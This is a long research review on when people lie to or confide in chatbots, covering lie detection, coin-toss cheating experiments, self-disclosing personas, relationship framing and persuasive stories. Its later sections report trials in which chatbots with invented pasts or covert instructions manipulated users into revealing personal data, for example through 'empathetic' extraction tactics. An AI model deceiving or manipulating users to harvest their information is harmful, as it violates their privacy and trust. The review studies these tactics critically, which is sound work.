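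Suppose a clinic had a detector that was right 59% of the time for liars and truthful patients alike, and used it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 were lying about alcohol. It would flag 59 of the liars and 369 (41%) of the 900 truthful patients, so only about 14% of the flagged patients would have lied. In BYU's account of their experiment, two of Derrick's colleagues similarly warned that people shouldn't assume someone is lying because a reply is slow.

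Unaided people are no better at this; they are about 54% accurate, according to the same account. What people say seems more informative than how they behave while saying it. Altuncu, Franqueira and colleagues (2020), in *DDD (Digital Data Deception) Technology Watch Newsletter*, summarise a review of human lie detection by the communication researcher Timothy Levine. Studies from before 2006, which mostly relied on behavioural cues, also averaged 54% accuracy. Later approaches that relied on the content and context of a statement, on persuasion or on the strategic use of evidence all exceeded 70%.

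These approaches might suit a skilled chatbot, which could ask what the patient drank on Friday and Saturday and compare the answers with her weekly total. A static bot would need a script for every case to do this. It is unclear whether comparing answers would make up for the weaker timing cue, and this can't be inferred from Levine's figures because they come from people judging people.

### A cue that is harder to control

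*Interviewing Suspects with Avatars* (2016) describes an experiment on skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress and is harder to control than typing speed. Graduate students handled an absent employee's paperwork in what they thought was a test of management skills. Most signed a contract that only the employee was allowed to sign. An experimenter then told them about the problem and sent them to be interviewed by an animated character, with a letter advising them to tell the truth, to lie throughout, or to lie only about the signature. A hidden person operated the character, but the experimenters left students unsure whether it ran on its own.

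Of the 79 students in the analysis, those who lied throughout had higher skin conductance than those who told the truth. The difference was clear among students who leaned towards thinking that a human controlled the character (p = 0.001), but undetectable among those who leaned towards thinking a computer did (p = 0.73). Liars in the second group had lower skin conductance than liars in the first, while truth-tellers had higher.

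The students formed these beliefs for themselves and reported them after the interview, so the causation could run the other way. Someone who felt nervous while lying might have concluded that a person was watching. *Virtual Interrogation*, Plochg's master's thesis with 72 participants, also found that skin conductance separated liars from truth-tellers best when people thought a human controlled the interrogator. Plochg recommends telling suspects that a human is in control, which would deceive them whenever software conducted the interview.

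Together with the typing experiments, these results suggest that a more human-like questioner gives liars a stronger reason to manage the behavior they can control, while making them more agitated in ways they can't. A border agency with skin sensors might benefit from a human-like interviewer, but a clinic whose chatbot records only keystrokes would have only the weaker cue. However, neither skin-conductance experiment varied conversational skill, and believing that a human operates a character isn't the same as finding a chatbot skilled.

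### How often do people lie to machines?

Researchers can measure how often people lie by giving them a task in which they are free to lie and the average honest result is known from chance. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 people from the participant pool of two Zurich universities to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each reported win paid two Swiss francs, so a participant could earn up to 20 francs by lying, and no one could prove it.

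Honest participants should report wins on about half their tosses. If people also misreport a share m of their losing tosses, the proportion of reported wins (p) will be:

p = 0.5 + 0.5 × m, so m = 2p − 1

If a group reports 62% wins, then m is 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 24%. The researchers call this the cheating rate. It varied with how people reported their results:

| Who or what received the report | Reported wins | Cheating rate |
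|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice call | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| A person, by text chat | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| A recording of the experimenter's voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| An online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

People cheated significantly less on the live call than with the recording (p = 0.025). This comparison is the most informative because participants heard an experimenter's voice and spoke their results aloud in both, but only the live call had a person on the line. In writing, they cheated less in a chat with a person than on a form (p = 0.033). Speaking instead of typing made little difference. The researchers knew participants' names in every condition and told them that nobody would question their results, so people most likely cheated less because a person was present when they reported.

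In its account of the research, the University of Michigan School of Information describes the combined rates, 9% for a person and 22% for a "bot", as the percentage of participants who cheated. These figures match the pooled cheating rates, which measure the share of losing tosses that were misreported. A rate of 22% could mean that about a fifth of people misreported every loss or that everyone misreported about a fifth of theirs.

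People also told more extreme lies to a machine than to a person. If everyone had reported honestly, 5.5% of participants would have claimed eight or more wins. Instead, 8.4% claimed that many when reporting to a person, and 20.9% did when reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which are flattering but believable, were about equally common in both cases. The researchers infer that people wanted to seem honest to another person and so avoided suspicious results, even though they could not have been caught.

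In a further experiment, 380 new participants did a round of coin tosses and then chose whether to report a second round by calling a person or filling in a form. About half chose each. Participants were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional win they had claimed in the first round. People who had probably lied therefore tended to avoid reporting to a person.

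The machines in these experiments were a form and a recorded human voice. Neither was a chatbot, since neither could respond to what people said. The main data were collected in 2013 and 2014. The recording was slightly human-like but had no conversational skill, so its failure to reduce cheating is weak evidence about how people would behave with a system that seems to understand them.

Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, came closer to testing this. They had people report the result of a private random draw to either a chatbot or a human, and varied how much agency, or apparent capacity to act for oneself, each one showed. More signs of agency made people more honest with the human but not with the chatbot. In an earlier version of the research, people were least honest with an artificial agent that showed no agency and most honest with a human who showed agency.

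Biener and Waeber also found that participants were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a human, whereas the Zurich participants cheated about twice as much on a form as in a chat. If Biener and Waeber are right, replacing a form with a chatbot could make answers less honest, even though neither involves a person.

### Presence, detection and the reason for lying

A machine's presence can discourage cheating to some extent. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less beside a robot or a digital avatar that signalled awareness of the situation than they did alone, even when the machine couldn't intervene. The experiments only compared being with a machine to being alone, so a person might have a stronger effect.

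Research on tax suggests that people also consider whether a machine could catch them lying. In a 2020 study of 211 taxpayers, Ethan LaMothe and Donna Bobek found that people were more willing to lie to tax software than to a human tax professional. Participants felt that the software had less social presence and that lies to it were harder to detect, and these two perceptions together accounted for the difference. Murakami and Taguchi's *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?* likewise found less compliant reporting to a computer auditor than to a human one.

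People lie more to machines than to humans in some settings, but believing that a machine is sophisticated can narrow the gap. In *Evading the algorithm* (Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues, 2023), participants played a game in which an inspector might check their taxes. They evaded more often with automated inspectors than with human ones, but after they had experienced different inspectors, they evaded less with one described as a complex AI than with one described as a simple algorithm.

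*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reports that people cheated by similar amounts with human and machine auditors when they knew how the checks worked. When the checking rules were ambiguous, people cheated more with the machine and were more likely to be either completely honest or as dishonest as possible. Modest, believable lies were more common with a person, as with the coin tosses.

A skilled chatbot might therefore discourage lying because it seems clever enough to notice. But fluency is poor evidence that a system can check anything, and users may learn this. None of these experiments on cheating compared a fluent language model with a clumsy one, so they can't show whether better conversation makes people more honest. Research on lying through machines doesn't answer this question either. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that people cheated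 more when they delegated a task to a machine agent, but they were using the machine to cheat rather than lying to it.

The coin-toss experiments also don't show that the patient will lie more to the clinic's chatbot than to her doctor. Participants in those experiments lied for money, and wanting to look honest to another person gave them a reason not to. The patient lies to look good, so she has more reason to lie when she is talking to a person. Concern for their image can therefore explain why people both cheat less in front of another person and admit to fewer drinks. People who give fake personal data to an intrusive chatbot may instead be protecting their privacy. Replacing telephone staff with a chatbot might lead to more inflated claims at an insurer but more honest reports of drinking at a clinic.

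## How does the story a chatbot tells change what users disclose?

What the patient hides depends partly on who she thinks is listening and what she thinks will happen to her answer. The clinic's chatbot could influence both by telling her a story before it asks how much she drinks. It could say that it once drank too much itself, that it is a stranger who will forget whatever she types, or that a woman much like her nearly died in surgery because nobody knew about her drinking. These are examples of narrative framing, which is the story an agent tells about itself, its relationship to the user, or the topic.

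When researchers gave a chatbot a story about itself, they usually examined what people typed in reply. The main experiment on stories about the chatbot's relationship with the user instead measured how comfortable people felt, and the experiments on stories about the topic being discussed measured how close a danger felt.

### A chatbot that confides first

When one person confides something, the other often feels some pressure to confide something similar, which is called reciprocity. In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Nass's colleague Youngme Moon tested whether this also happens with machines. People disclosed more intimate information to a computer once it had disclosed something first, and the sequence of questions also affected how likely they were to disclose. A second experiment suggested that such exchanges also affect how people behave in later interactions.

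*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes a longer test, which Lee and colleagues first published in 2020. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan spent seven to ten minutes a day with a mostly scripted chatbot. It asked everyone about their mood and their day. Every other day it also asked two sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them or how they would prefer to die. Before those questions, the bot made small talk with two of the three groups and talked about itself. It kept to general remarks with one group (low disclosure) and shared thoughts and feelings with the other (high disclosure). The third group apparently had no small talk.

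The bot revealed nothing about itself while asking the sensitive questions, and students could skip any of them. Two raters then coded how much information, thought and feeling the answers contained.

| Answers to sensitive questions | Disclosing bots compared with the non-disclosing bot | High disclosure compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer with both | Longer |
| Feelings | More with both | No significant difference |
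| Thoughts | No significant overall difference, but the groups diverged over time | No significant difference |
| Factual information | No significant difference | No significant difference |

If the third group had no small talk, comparing it with the others can't show that the bot's disclosures about itself mattered, because any friendly chat might have had the same effect. Comparing the low- and high-disclosure groups is cleaner, but they clearly differed only in the length of their answers. The reported p-values may also overstate the evidence. Each student answered about 20 sensitive questions, and Lee describes allowing for differences between questions but doesn't mention allowing for differences between students, so the analysis may have treated one talkative student's answers as independent.

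The patient's ten drinks would count as factual information, the category in which Lee found no effect. A disclosing bot might therefore get her to write more about her shame without making her more likely to give the number. The students' feelings towards the bot changed more clearly than their answers did. After three weeks, they rated their intimacy with the high-disclosure bot at 5.87 out of 7, compared with 4.75 for the bot that disclosed nothing.

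In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) avoided the control-group problem by giving everyone small talk. They randomly assigned 372 people to chatbots that combined prepared lines with replies from an early generative model. In conversations about films and COVID-19, one bot disclosed only facts, another added opinions, a third added emotions, and a fourth matched the user's level of disclosure. Users disclosed at a higher level when the bot consistently showed emotion. This is better evidence that the content of a bot's disclosures matters, though admitting a fear of horror films carries little risk for most people. Users were also more inclined to accept the emotional bot's recommendations, so a developer could use reciprocity to sell things or collect data as well as to help people open up.

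In a smaller project, *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo built a bot that shares its own worries before asking students about theirs, to test whether this makes their answers more accurate. Stress scores based on these conversations came within one point of a standard stress inventory 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the same bot without self-disclosure. However, the inventory is also a questionnaire, and a student who plays down their stress in both places would count as a match. The agreement therefore shows that students answered consistently, but not necessarily honestly.

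### Confidences or questions?

A chatbot that talks about itself usually asks questions too, and those questions may prompt much of what users disclose. Croes, Antheunis and colleagues (2022), in *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, coded 420 conversations between 60 people and Kuki, a scripted social chatbot that presents itself as an 18-year-old from Leeds. Each person chatted with it seven times over three weeks. Questions made up 28% of Kuki's utterances and 21% of the users'. Users disclosed slightly more often than Kuki did, and their disclosures were more intimate.

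Users disclosed more in conversations where Kuki asked more questions. When the share of questions among Kuki's utterances was ten percentage points higher, the share of disclosures among the user's was about five points higher. Users also made more intimate disclosures when Kuki asked more intimate questions. Kuki's own disclosures were not significantly related to how intimate the user's were (p = 0.088), but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so there may still be a link.

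These are correlations within conversations, and a talkative user may have prompted more questions from Kuki. The result is also close to true by definition, because the coders counted an answer to "Where do you live?" as a disclosure. Still, it suggests that asking more questions, such as a clinic asking more about drinking, could be a simpler alternative to giving the chatbot an invented life story.

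### A persona that shares the user's problem

A language model can invent a past to suit whoever it is talking to. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o asked people about a real career concern. It then wrote five characters who had faced and overcome something similar, and the user chose one to talk to. For a computer science student worried about getting into research, it might create a 26-year-old graduate who had found a way in. Other participants talked to a version of GPT-4o with no persona, or to one that made brief, generic remarks about its own feelings and preferences.

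Among the 170 people in the analysis, the matched persona improved rapport. Users rated the relevance of the agent with this persona at 5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.19 for the version with no persona and 4.24 for the one with generic remarks. They also felt a stronger bond with the matched agent. The researchers acknowledge that letting users choose the character may have contributed to this.

The researchers also had GPT-4o score each message's depth of disclosure from 0 to 3, and counted scores of 2 or more as deep. Users of the matched persona made a deep disclosure after 62% of the bot's deep disclosures and after 25% of its other messages. With the generic remarks, the figures were 43% and 45%. The researchers conclude that the matched persona strengthens reciprocity.

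That sounds as if people told the matched persona more, but the average scores in their appendix point the other way:

| Average depth of disclosure (0 to 3) | No persona | Generic remarks | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, in the preliminary chat | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| User, in the main chat | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Bot, in the main chat | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Users disclosed least to the matched persona. The percentages are compatible with this because the bot rarely made deep disclosures. Its messages had an average depth of 0.44, so at most 22% of them can have scored 2 or more. If users disclosed deeply after 62% of those messages and 25% of the rest, they did so after at most 33% overall (0.22 × 62 + 0.78 × 25), compared with 38% without a persona. This estimate is rough because the researchers averaged their percentages across participants, but it shows how a persona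 could concentrate users' disclosures at certain moments without increasing the total.

The persona may not have reduced disclosure either. The group that later met it was already disclosing less in the preliminary chat, before any persona appeared. From the preliminary chat to the main one, average depth fell by nearly the same amount in that group (0.61) as in the group without a persona (0.64). It fell by 0.48 with the generic remarks. The safest reading is that the matched persona improved rapport but had little effect on the overall depth of disclosure.

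One possible reason is that part of the conversation became about the bot. For example, a patient might ask the chatbot how it gave up drinking instead of talking about her own drinking. Users expressed more empathy towards the matched persona than towards the other versions, though still not much.

### A past that never happened

The matched persona falsely told a user that it had "successfully secured a promotion". An invented past like this is often meant to get users to disclose true information in return. Introducing a chatbot as a human research assistant, as Warren-Smith's team did with Sam, is a more complete deception of the same kind.

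People who know they are talking to a program may treat its life story as fiction. Lee's students knew that the bot was automated, and both the researchers and the bot told them that a human counsellor's background and experience had shaped it. Lee borrowed this approach from an experiment by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues, in which virtual counsellors told human life stories as their own or as someone else's. Users seemed more engaged when the counsellor told the story in the first person, and they did not report finding it dishonest.

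However, the fact that users don't feel deceived is weak evidence that they weren't misled. A patient may know that the chatbot never drank but still assume that its story of an easy recovery describes a real person's experience. Oh, Jung and colleagues warn that chatbots that pretend to share a user's experience could create undue trust or discourage people from seeking professional help, especially in medicine or after trauma. Their own experiment was about careers, which they consider a comparatively low-risk setting.

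Some users also notice the technique and dislike it. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot described its supposed past conversations with other people, but participants did not always feel that it was disclosing anything about itself. One wanted to hear about the robot's attributes instead of its experiences. Another wanted it to share first and felt that it was "trying to trick me into talking". Obviously artificial self-disclosure could therefore make a guarded person more guarded, although the researchers did not set out to measure concealment.

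A chatbot may be able to encourage disclosure by sharing other people's experiences instead of a past of its own. Disclosing first may help partly because it shows users what sort of answer is acceptable, and other people's experiences could show that too. In a later experiment, Lee had a chatbot share the experiences of other people who were learning to keep a journal, which led users to disclose deeper thoughts. Some found the chatbot less engaging when it shared only success stories. A clinic's chatbot could likewise tell the patient, truthfully, that many people find they drink more than they meant to.

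### A stranger or a companion

People sometimes tell a stranger things they would keep from a friend, because they will never see the stranger again, but they also confide in friends because they trust them. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested which kind of relationship suits a chatbot. Ephemerality means that the conversation leaves no lasting trace.

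The researchers randomly assigned 127 American adults to one of two chatbots. One called itself a "friendly stranger" that did not know the user, would not remember the conversation and could therefore avoid judging them. The other called itself a "friendly companion" that would remember what the user shared and get to know them better. Everyone had two conversations, about a day apart and typically three to four minutes long. In the second, the companion displayed the earlier conversation above the new one, while the stranger started afresh.

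One conversation covered facts, such as favourite books and sports. The other covered emotions, with questions about loneliness, close relationships and painful losses. Half the participants started with the facts and half with the emotions. The questions were scripted, and GPT-4o wrote only short acknowledgements of the answers, so the two bots differed mainly in their stories about the relationship. These were the averages for the emotional conversation:

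| When the emotional questions came | Chatbot | Comfort (1 to 7) | Enjoyment (1 to 7) | Self-rated honesty (1 to 7) | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Stranger | 5.92 | 5.09 | 6.60 | 83 |
| First day | Companion | 5.20 | 4.88 | 6.34 | 66 |
| Second day | Stranger | 6.04 | 4.77 | 6.62 | 90 |
| Second day | Companion | 5.87 | 5.70 | 6.43 | 80 |

When the emotional questions came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger (p = 0.016). When the questions about books and sports came first, the difference in comfort nearly disappeared, and people enjoyed the emotional conversation more with the companion (p = 0.03). They were also more eager to keep talking to it.

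Cox and colleagues explain this with Altman and Taylor's social penetration theory, which holds that people disclose more intimate things as a relationship develops. A question about loneliness is too intimate for a first meeting with a companion. After a day of harmless questions, it comes about when a new friend might ask it. One participant wrote that starting with "safe/easy" topics had made it easier to open up later. The stranger's appeal doesn't depend on a developing relationship, because it lies in the user being able to reveal things without later consequences, which is equally true on both days.

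The explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence that order matters is weaker than it looks. If each row of the table represents about 32 people, the published averages and standard deviations give the change between the two days a p-value of roughly 0.19 for the comfort gap and 0.06 for the enjoyment gap. The researchers also compared six outcomes in several combinations, so one or two of the significant differences could be due to chance.

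None of this establishes that people disclosed more to the stranger. The researchers did not examine what participants wrote. Participants wrote more words to the stranger, but the difference was not significant overall or even for emotional questions (p = 0.10). Self-rated honesty did not differ significantly either. It averaged about 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for higher ratings, and participants who lied may not have admitted it.

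The written comments are closer to evidence of concealment. One person who talked to the companion "kept some responses vague" because they hesitated to go into their relationships, and another left out names and other identifying details. A third thought the companion was being friendly to harvest information. People who talked to the stranger often said they opened up because it promised to forget, and some compared the conversation to keeping a diary. These are individuals' explanations of their own behaviour, so they suggest why people might hold back but don't show how many did so with each bot.

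The experiment also leaves unclear which part of the story mattered, because the stranger story combined a different role, a promise about data and a reason to expect no judgement. Users might have felt just as comfortable with a bot that called itself a companion but deleted every conversation. There was no version without a story, so the experiment can't show whether the stranger story made people more comfortable or the companion story made them less so.

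The promise to forget led some people to expect sensitive questions, and one was disappointed when the stranger asked about nothing they would consider a secret. The promise was also not entirely true, because the researchers logged what everyone typed to fix technical problems and count words, although they did not read it. It would be even less true at a clinic, where a chatbot takes a medical history in order to pass it on. "I won't remember this" would at best be accurate about the program, and the patient would probably think it applied to her record too.

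People's beliefs about the chatbot mattered separately from its story. Those who thought chatbots could be intelligent felt closer to the bot and enjoyed the conversation more, but they wrote about seven fewer words for each extra point on a seven-point scale of this belief. Cox and colleagues suggest that people leave out details when they trust a listener to fill them in. Closeness, comfort and the amount people write can therefore change in different directions, so a clinic can't use one as a substitute for another.

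### A story about the danger

A chatbot can also tell a story about what might happen to the user instead of one about itself. The main theory of why this could be persuasive is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. Someone who is absorbed pictures the events and follows the characters, and has less attention left for arguing with the message. If a leaflet tells a patient to be honest before surgery, she may think of reasons why her case is different. She may be less likely to do this while reading a story about a woman who wasn't honest.

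*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories that people wrote about their own lives with a language model's help. Participants first described their circumstances. The system used these details to write the opening of a story, predict how events would affect the participant and plan a plot. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes and could accept or ignore short continuations that the system suggested.

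In the first experiment, 1,007 American adults took part, and the story concerned a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to the funding that trains doctors. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. The researchers compared the personalised stories with an expert-written story on the same subject and with using the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the danger felt and how strongly people supported policies to prevent it. The table gives the advantage of the personalised story in standard deviations:

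| Compared with | Closeness, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Policy support, science funding | Policy support, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personalised stories reliably made a danger feel closer, but they changed opinions much less reliably. The researchers suspect that people already had firmer views on science funding than on satellites.

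Absorption in the story, or transportation, does not seem to explain the advantage over the expert-written stories. Of the effect on policy support, the researchers attributed 0.15 standard deviations to closeness alone, 0.05 to closeness increasing absorption, and no detectable amount to absorption alone. Participants reported their closeness, absorption and policy support at the same time, so these figures can't prove what caused what. The comparison suggests that personal details work by making a danger feel relevant. Both kinds of story may have absorbed people, however, so it doesn't rule out that stories in general lower people's resistance.

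### From perceived risk to disclosure

These experiments apply to disclosure only by analogy, because they measured what people thought about a public risk and nobody had anything to confess. At most, they make it plausible that a personalised story could change how dangerous hiding her drinking seems to the patient. A story about an anaesthetist who didn't know about a patient's drinking may make silence seem riskier, so she may give the true number. But she may type "six" if she reads about a woman who lost her driving licence after her drinking appeared in her records, because honesty may then seem riskier. Both stories would work by making a danger feel close, so we can't predict from that effect alone whether a story will make people more open.

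The effect could also be weaker for the patient because she differs from the participants. In the science-funding experiment, the personalised story scored higher on closeness than the expert-written one by 0.55 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject, but by only 0.16 among those who knew more. A woman who has thought about her drinking for years may have little left to imagine. Detail could also backfire. Some participants rejected the 14-month wait as unrealistic, and two people in the satellite experiment complained about invented personal details, including a phone call to an aunt who had died. A patient who notices a mistake like that may also doubt the chatbot's warning.

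Co-written stories would also make poor records of what someone has disclosed. Participants accepted 4,068 of the system's 23,496 suggestions. Most of the physical detail came from the system, while participants supplied more of the emotion. During early testing, people objected when the system finished a sentence beginning "I was" with a feeling they did not have, so the researchers instructed it to stop. A clinic that asked patients to write about their drinking this way would have to separate the text patients typed from the suggestions they accepted.

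None of these studies tested whether a persuasive story makes users conceal more. Moon, Lee and Liang measured how much people disclosed, Cox and colleagues measured how people felt about disclosing, and Ashkinaze and colleagues measured neither. A story could plausibly increase concealment by making the consequences of honesty vivid or by making users suspicious of the chatbot's motives. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave participants some warning by telling them the general scenario in advance, but they point out that another developer could omit this warning.

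## Can a chatbot be built to draw out more personal information?

A chatbot can also influence people covertly by collecting personal details while it appears only to chat. Zhan and colleagues ran the trial discussed earlier mainly to find out whether a developer can increase disclosure this way and which approach works best.

### Four ways of asking

The 12 chatbots combined three language models with four sets of instructions, and about 42 of the 502 participants used each chatbot. The models were all open, ran on the university's own computers, and were much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

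The ordinary bots had no instructions to collect personal details. The direct bots asked for them openly throughout the conversation, and the help-first bots dealt with the user's request before asking. The empathetic bots, which the researchers call reciprocal, also helped and asked, but added sympathy, accepted the user's feelings without judgement, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

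Participants chose their own topics. They knew only that the researchers wanted to hear about their experience with a chatbot. They learned the real purpose at the end, when they could withdraw their data.

| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | Verified fakers (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Lower than direct and help-first | Higher than direct and help-first | 3 |
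| Empathetic | More than ordinary, fewer than the other two | Lower than direct and help-first | Higher than direct, similar to ordinary | 4 |
| Help-first | Most (tied) | Higher | Lower than ordinary | 17 |
| Direct | Most (tied) | Higher | Lower than ordinary and empathetic | 16 |

Zhan and colleagues charted how many details each group disclosed but did not give averages, so the size of the differences is hard to judge, though their direction is clear. Chance could hardly explain the differences in the amount collected, except between the direct and help-first bots, which tied (p < 0.001 for each of the other pairs).

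The gap between the ordinary bots and the others mainly shows that people answer when a chatbot asks. The ordinary bots rarely asked for personal details, so their users had little reason to mention their age or job. Croes and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Kuki.

Comparing the three kinds of data-seeking bot is more informative, because they did not differ significantly in how often they asked. The researchers had expected the help-first bots to collect the most, on the theory that people trade privacy for benefits. The direct bots collected about as much, but this doesn't refute the theory, because they often helped first without being told to.

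### Less data, but fewer fakes

In this trial, the direct and help-first bots both collected significantly more personal details than the empathetic ones. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), nevertheless describes the empathetic strategy as the most effective, and the paper's abstract is worded similarly. The researchers rank it first because it collected far more than an ordinary bot while arousing little suspicion.

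King's College London also announced that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. The paper's text doesn't include this figure, and a ratio is a poor summary when the ordinary bots collected almost nothing. A malicious bot that collects ten details per person would collect ten times as much as an ordinary bot that averages one detail, and twenty times as much as one that averages half a detail. The difference between those two ordinary bots would be trivial.

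The empathetic bots' advantage was in how people reacted to their questions. Participants found their requests about as relevant and justified as the ordinary bots' requests. The researchers found signs of discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct bots and 19% of those with the help-first bots, but no participant reported any with the empathetic bots. One person said a direct bot made them feel "interrogated". Another asked a help-first bot for advice on changing jobs, but it asked for their name and age, and they had to repeat the question.

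A few people found the empathetic bots' stories about other people's experiences inauthentic or unnecessary, and one told the bot that it didn't need the information because it was "just an AI". Nobody complained about the supportive tone. This suggests that the sympathy and the relevant follow-up questions did more than the stories to draw out personal information, but the trial didn't test these features separately.

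People also gave the empathetic bots fewer false answers. Of the 37 people verified to have given false answers to a data-seeking bot, only four had talked to an empathetic one. If the three data-seeking strategies were equally likely to produce such users, four or fewer would occur about 0.2% of the time. The low number for the ordinary bots is less informative because those bots made few requests that users could answer falsely.

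The ratings of risk are harder to interpret because participants gave them after the conversation. The bots that people considered riskiest also collected the most details. A sense of risk may not have stopped people from answering, or they may have rated a bot as risky because they had just told it so much, such as their age, city and job.

### Why a data thief might settle for less

Suppose a direct bot collects ten details per person, 40% of them false, and an empathetic bot collects six, 5% of them false. The direct bot gets six true details per person and the empathetic bot gets 5.7, so they collect almost the same amount of true information. But a thief who relies on any one detail has a 40% chance of being wrong if it came from the direct bot, compared with 5% if it came from the empathetic bot.

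These numbers are invented, and Zhan and colleagues don't report what share of all the details were false, so either bot could be more useful to a thief. That also depends on what the thief wants. Someone who can test a phone number by calling it may prefer the bot that collects more details, while someone building a profile for a later fraud has more use for details that are likely to be true.

Users who feel interrogated and become suspicious may also leave, report the chatbot or refuse to come back. The trial could not measure these effects because it covered a single conversation and paid people to take part. Over several weeks, they would probably make the empathetic approach look better than it did in one session.

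A clinic has a legitimate reason to ask how much a patient drinks, and it needs an accurate answer more than a long list of facts. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and gets fewer false answers might therefore serve it better. The trial is only weak evidence for this, because its checks for fake data mostly covered harmless details.

*Power of Words* suggests that covertly collecting personal information doesn't necessarily put people off. In that experiment, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 84 people discuss study, work or everyday life in Chinese with chatbots that secretly sought personal information. Some bots used manipulative tactics, while others sought the information unobtrusively. The bots that adapted their tactics to the user got more information, yet people trusted them no less than they trusted the bots without tactics. Many participants assumed the chatbot needed the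 information to help them.

The size of the increase is uncertain. When bots using manipulative tactics tried to get a particular kind of information, they obtained some of it in 61.7% of conversations. For bots without these tactics, the paper reports 20.2% in one place and 32.7% in another, so the tactics either tripled the success rate or nearly doubled it. Zhang and colleagues also counted details without checking whether they were true, so false ones may account for some of the increase.

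### Fake names and vague answers

Users can resist a chatbot that asks too much by giving it fake data. A fake name lets them keep getting help without revealing much, whereas a refusal may interrupt the conversation or prompt the chatbot to ask again. In Zhan and colleagues' trial, some people told the chatbot they weren't giving their real names. One wrote "My name is Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)", and another asked to be called Knight because they didn't want to give their name.

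An openly fictitious name isn't a lie, because the user isn't trying to make anyone believe it. It can still corrupt the data if software records "Josh" and drops the explanation. Other participants gave true but vague answers, such as an age range, "Europe" or "a small city". Vagueness was more common than open invention, and it is a milder form of resistance that leaves the record accurate but less useful.

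People may also keep to a rule that they or someone else set before the conversation began. One participant in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues talked freely about their employer's software, then refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it. With a rule like this, the user doesn't have to judge whether the chatbot has a good reason for asking. But company policies don't cover most of what people confide to chatbots.

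Withholding details also protects people less than they might expect, because software can infer some of what they leave out. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, simulated 240 conversations about mental health. A language model played each user, working from a profile based on a national health survey. The researchers told this model to treat personal information as private and to be vague or change the subject when something was too sensitive. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the user, such as their age, education, occupation and history of counselling.

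Between 33% and 41% of each profile was recoverable. When the second model inferred a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 94.3% of the time. All but one conversation exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

Some of this success was easy to achieve. The researchers drew two thirds of the profiles from people with moderate or serious distress, so a guess that someone in a mental-health chat was distressed would usually be right. Three guesses also cover most of the options when a fact has only a few possible values. And a language model may portray a 50-year-old nurse in a stereotyped way that another language model can easily recognise. Wang and colleagues found that the simulated users disclosed about as much as clients in real counselling transcripts, but that doesn't rule out stereotyping.

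The experiment suggests that leaving a fact out doesn't reliably hide it. It provides less evidence about fake data, because the simulated users weren't told to lie. A false age might mislead the software, or other clues might reveal the true age.

### A larger model, or more questions?

The choice of model can also affect how much personal information a chatbot collects. Zhan and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The large Llama collected more details than the small one (p = 0.04) and the Mistral model (p = 0.0005). Participants didn't trust the large Llama less or consider it riskier, but they were more likely to feel that it asked for too much.

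The large Llama model often asked several personal questions at once, and one user complained that "Most people just ask one question at a time". The Mistral model usually asked for details in the first two or three exchanges, then went back to answering the user's questions. The large model may therefore have collected more personal information because it asked more questions. But it also conversed more naturally and gave better advice, and the trial can't separate the effect of that skill from the effect of asking more.

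Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4o and two Chinese models with about 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. When the bots sought a particular kind of information, the smaller Chinese model averaged 3.38 details per conversation, compared with 3.13 for GPT-4o and 3.06 for the larger Chinese model. But only about 14 people used each model in that part of the experiment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

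The experiments show that small models can collect a lot of personal information. Neither shows that a more capable model collects more when it asks the same questions. The first finding matters more for security because almost anyone can run a small model.

### A form that most people skipped

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 new people an ordinary web form that offered a more personalised chat in exchange for optional details such as age, city, income and religion. Only 12 people (24%) gave any, while more than 90% of those who used a data-seeking chatbot disclosed something.

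With 50 people, the true rate for the form could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But the two situations differed in other ways. People could skip the whole form with one click on "Continue Without", while chatbot users had to refuse or dodge each question. Chatbot users who mentioned a hobby while asking for advice also counted as disclosing it. And the researchers recruited the form group separately instead of randomly assigning people to a form or a chatbot.

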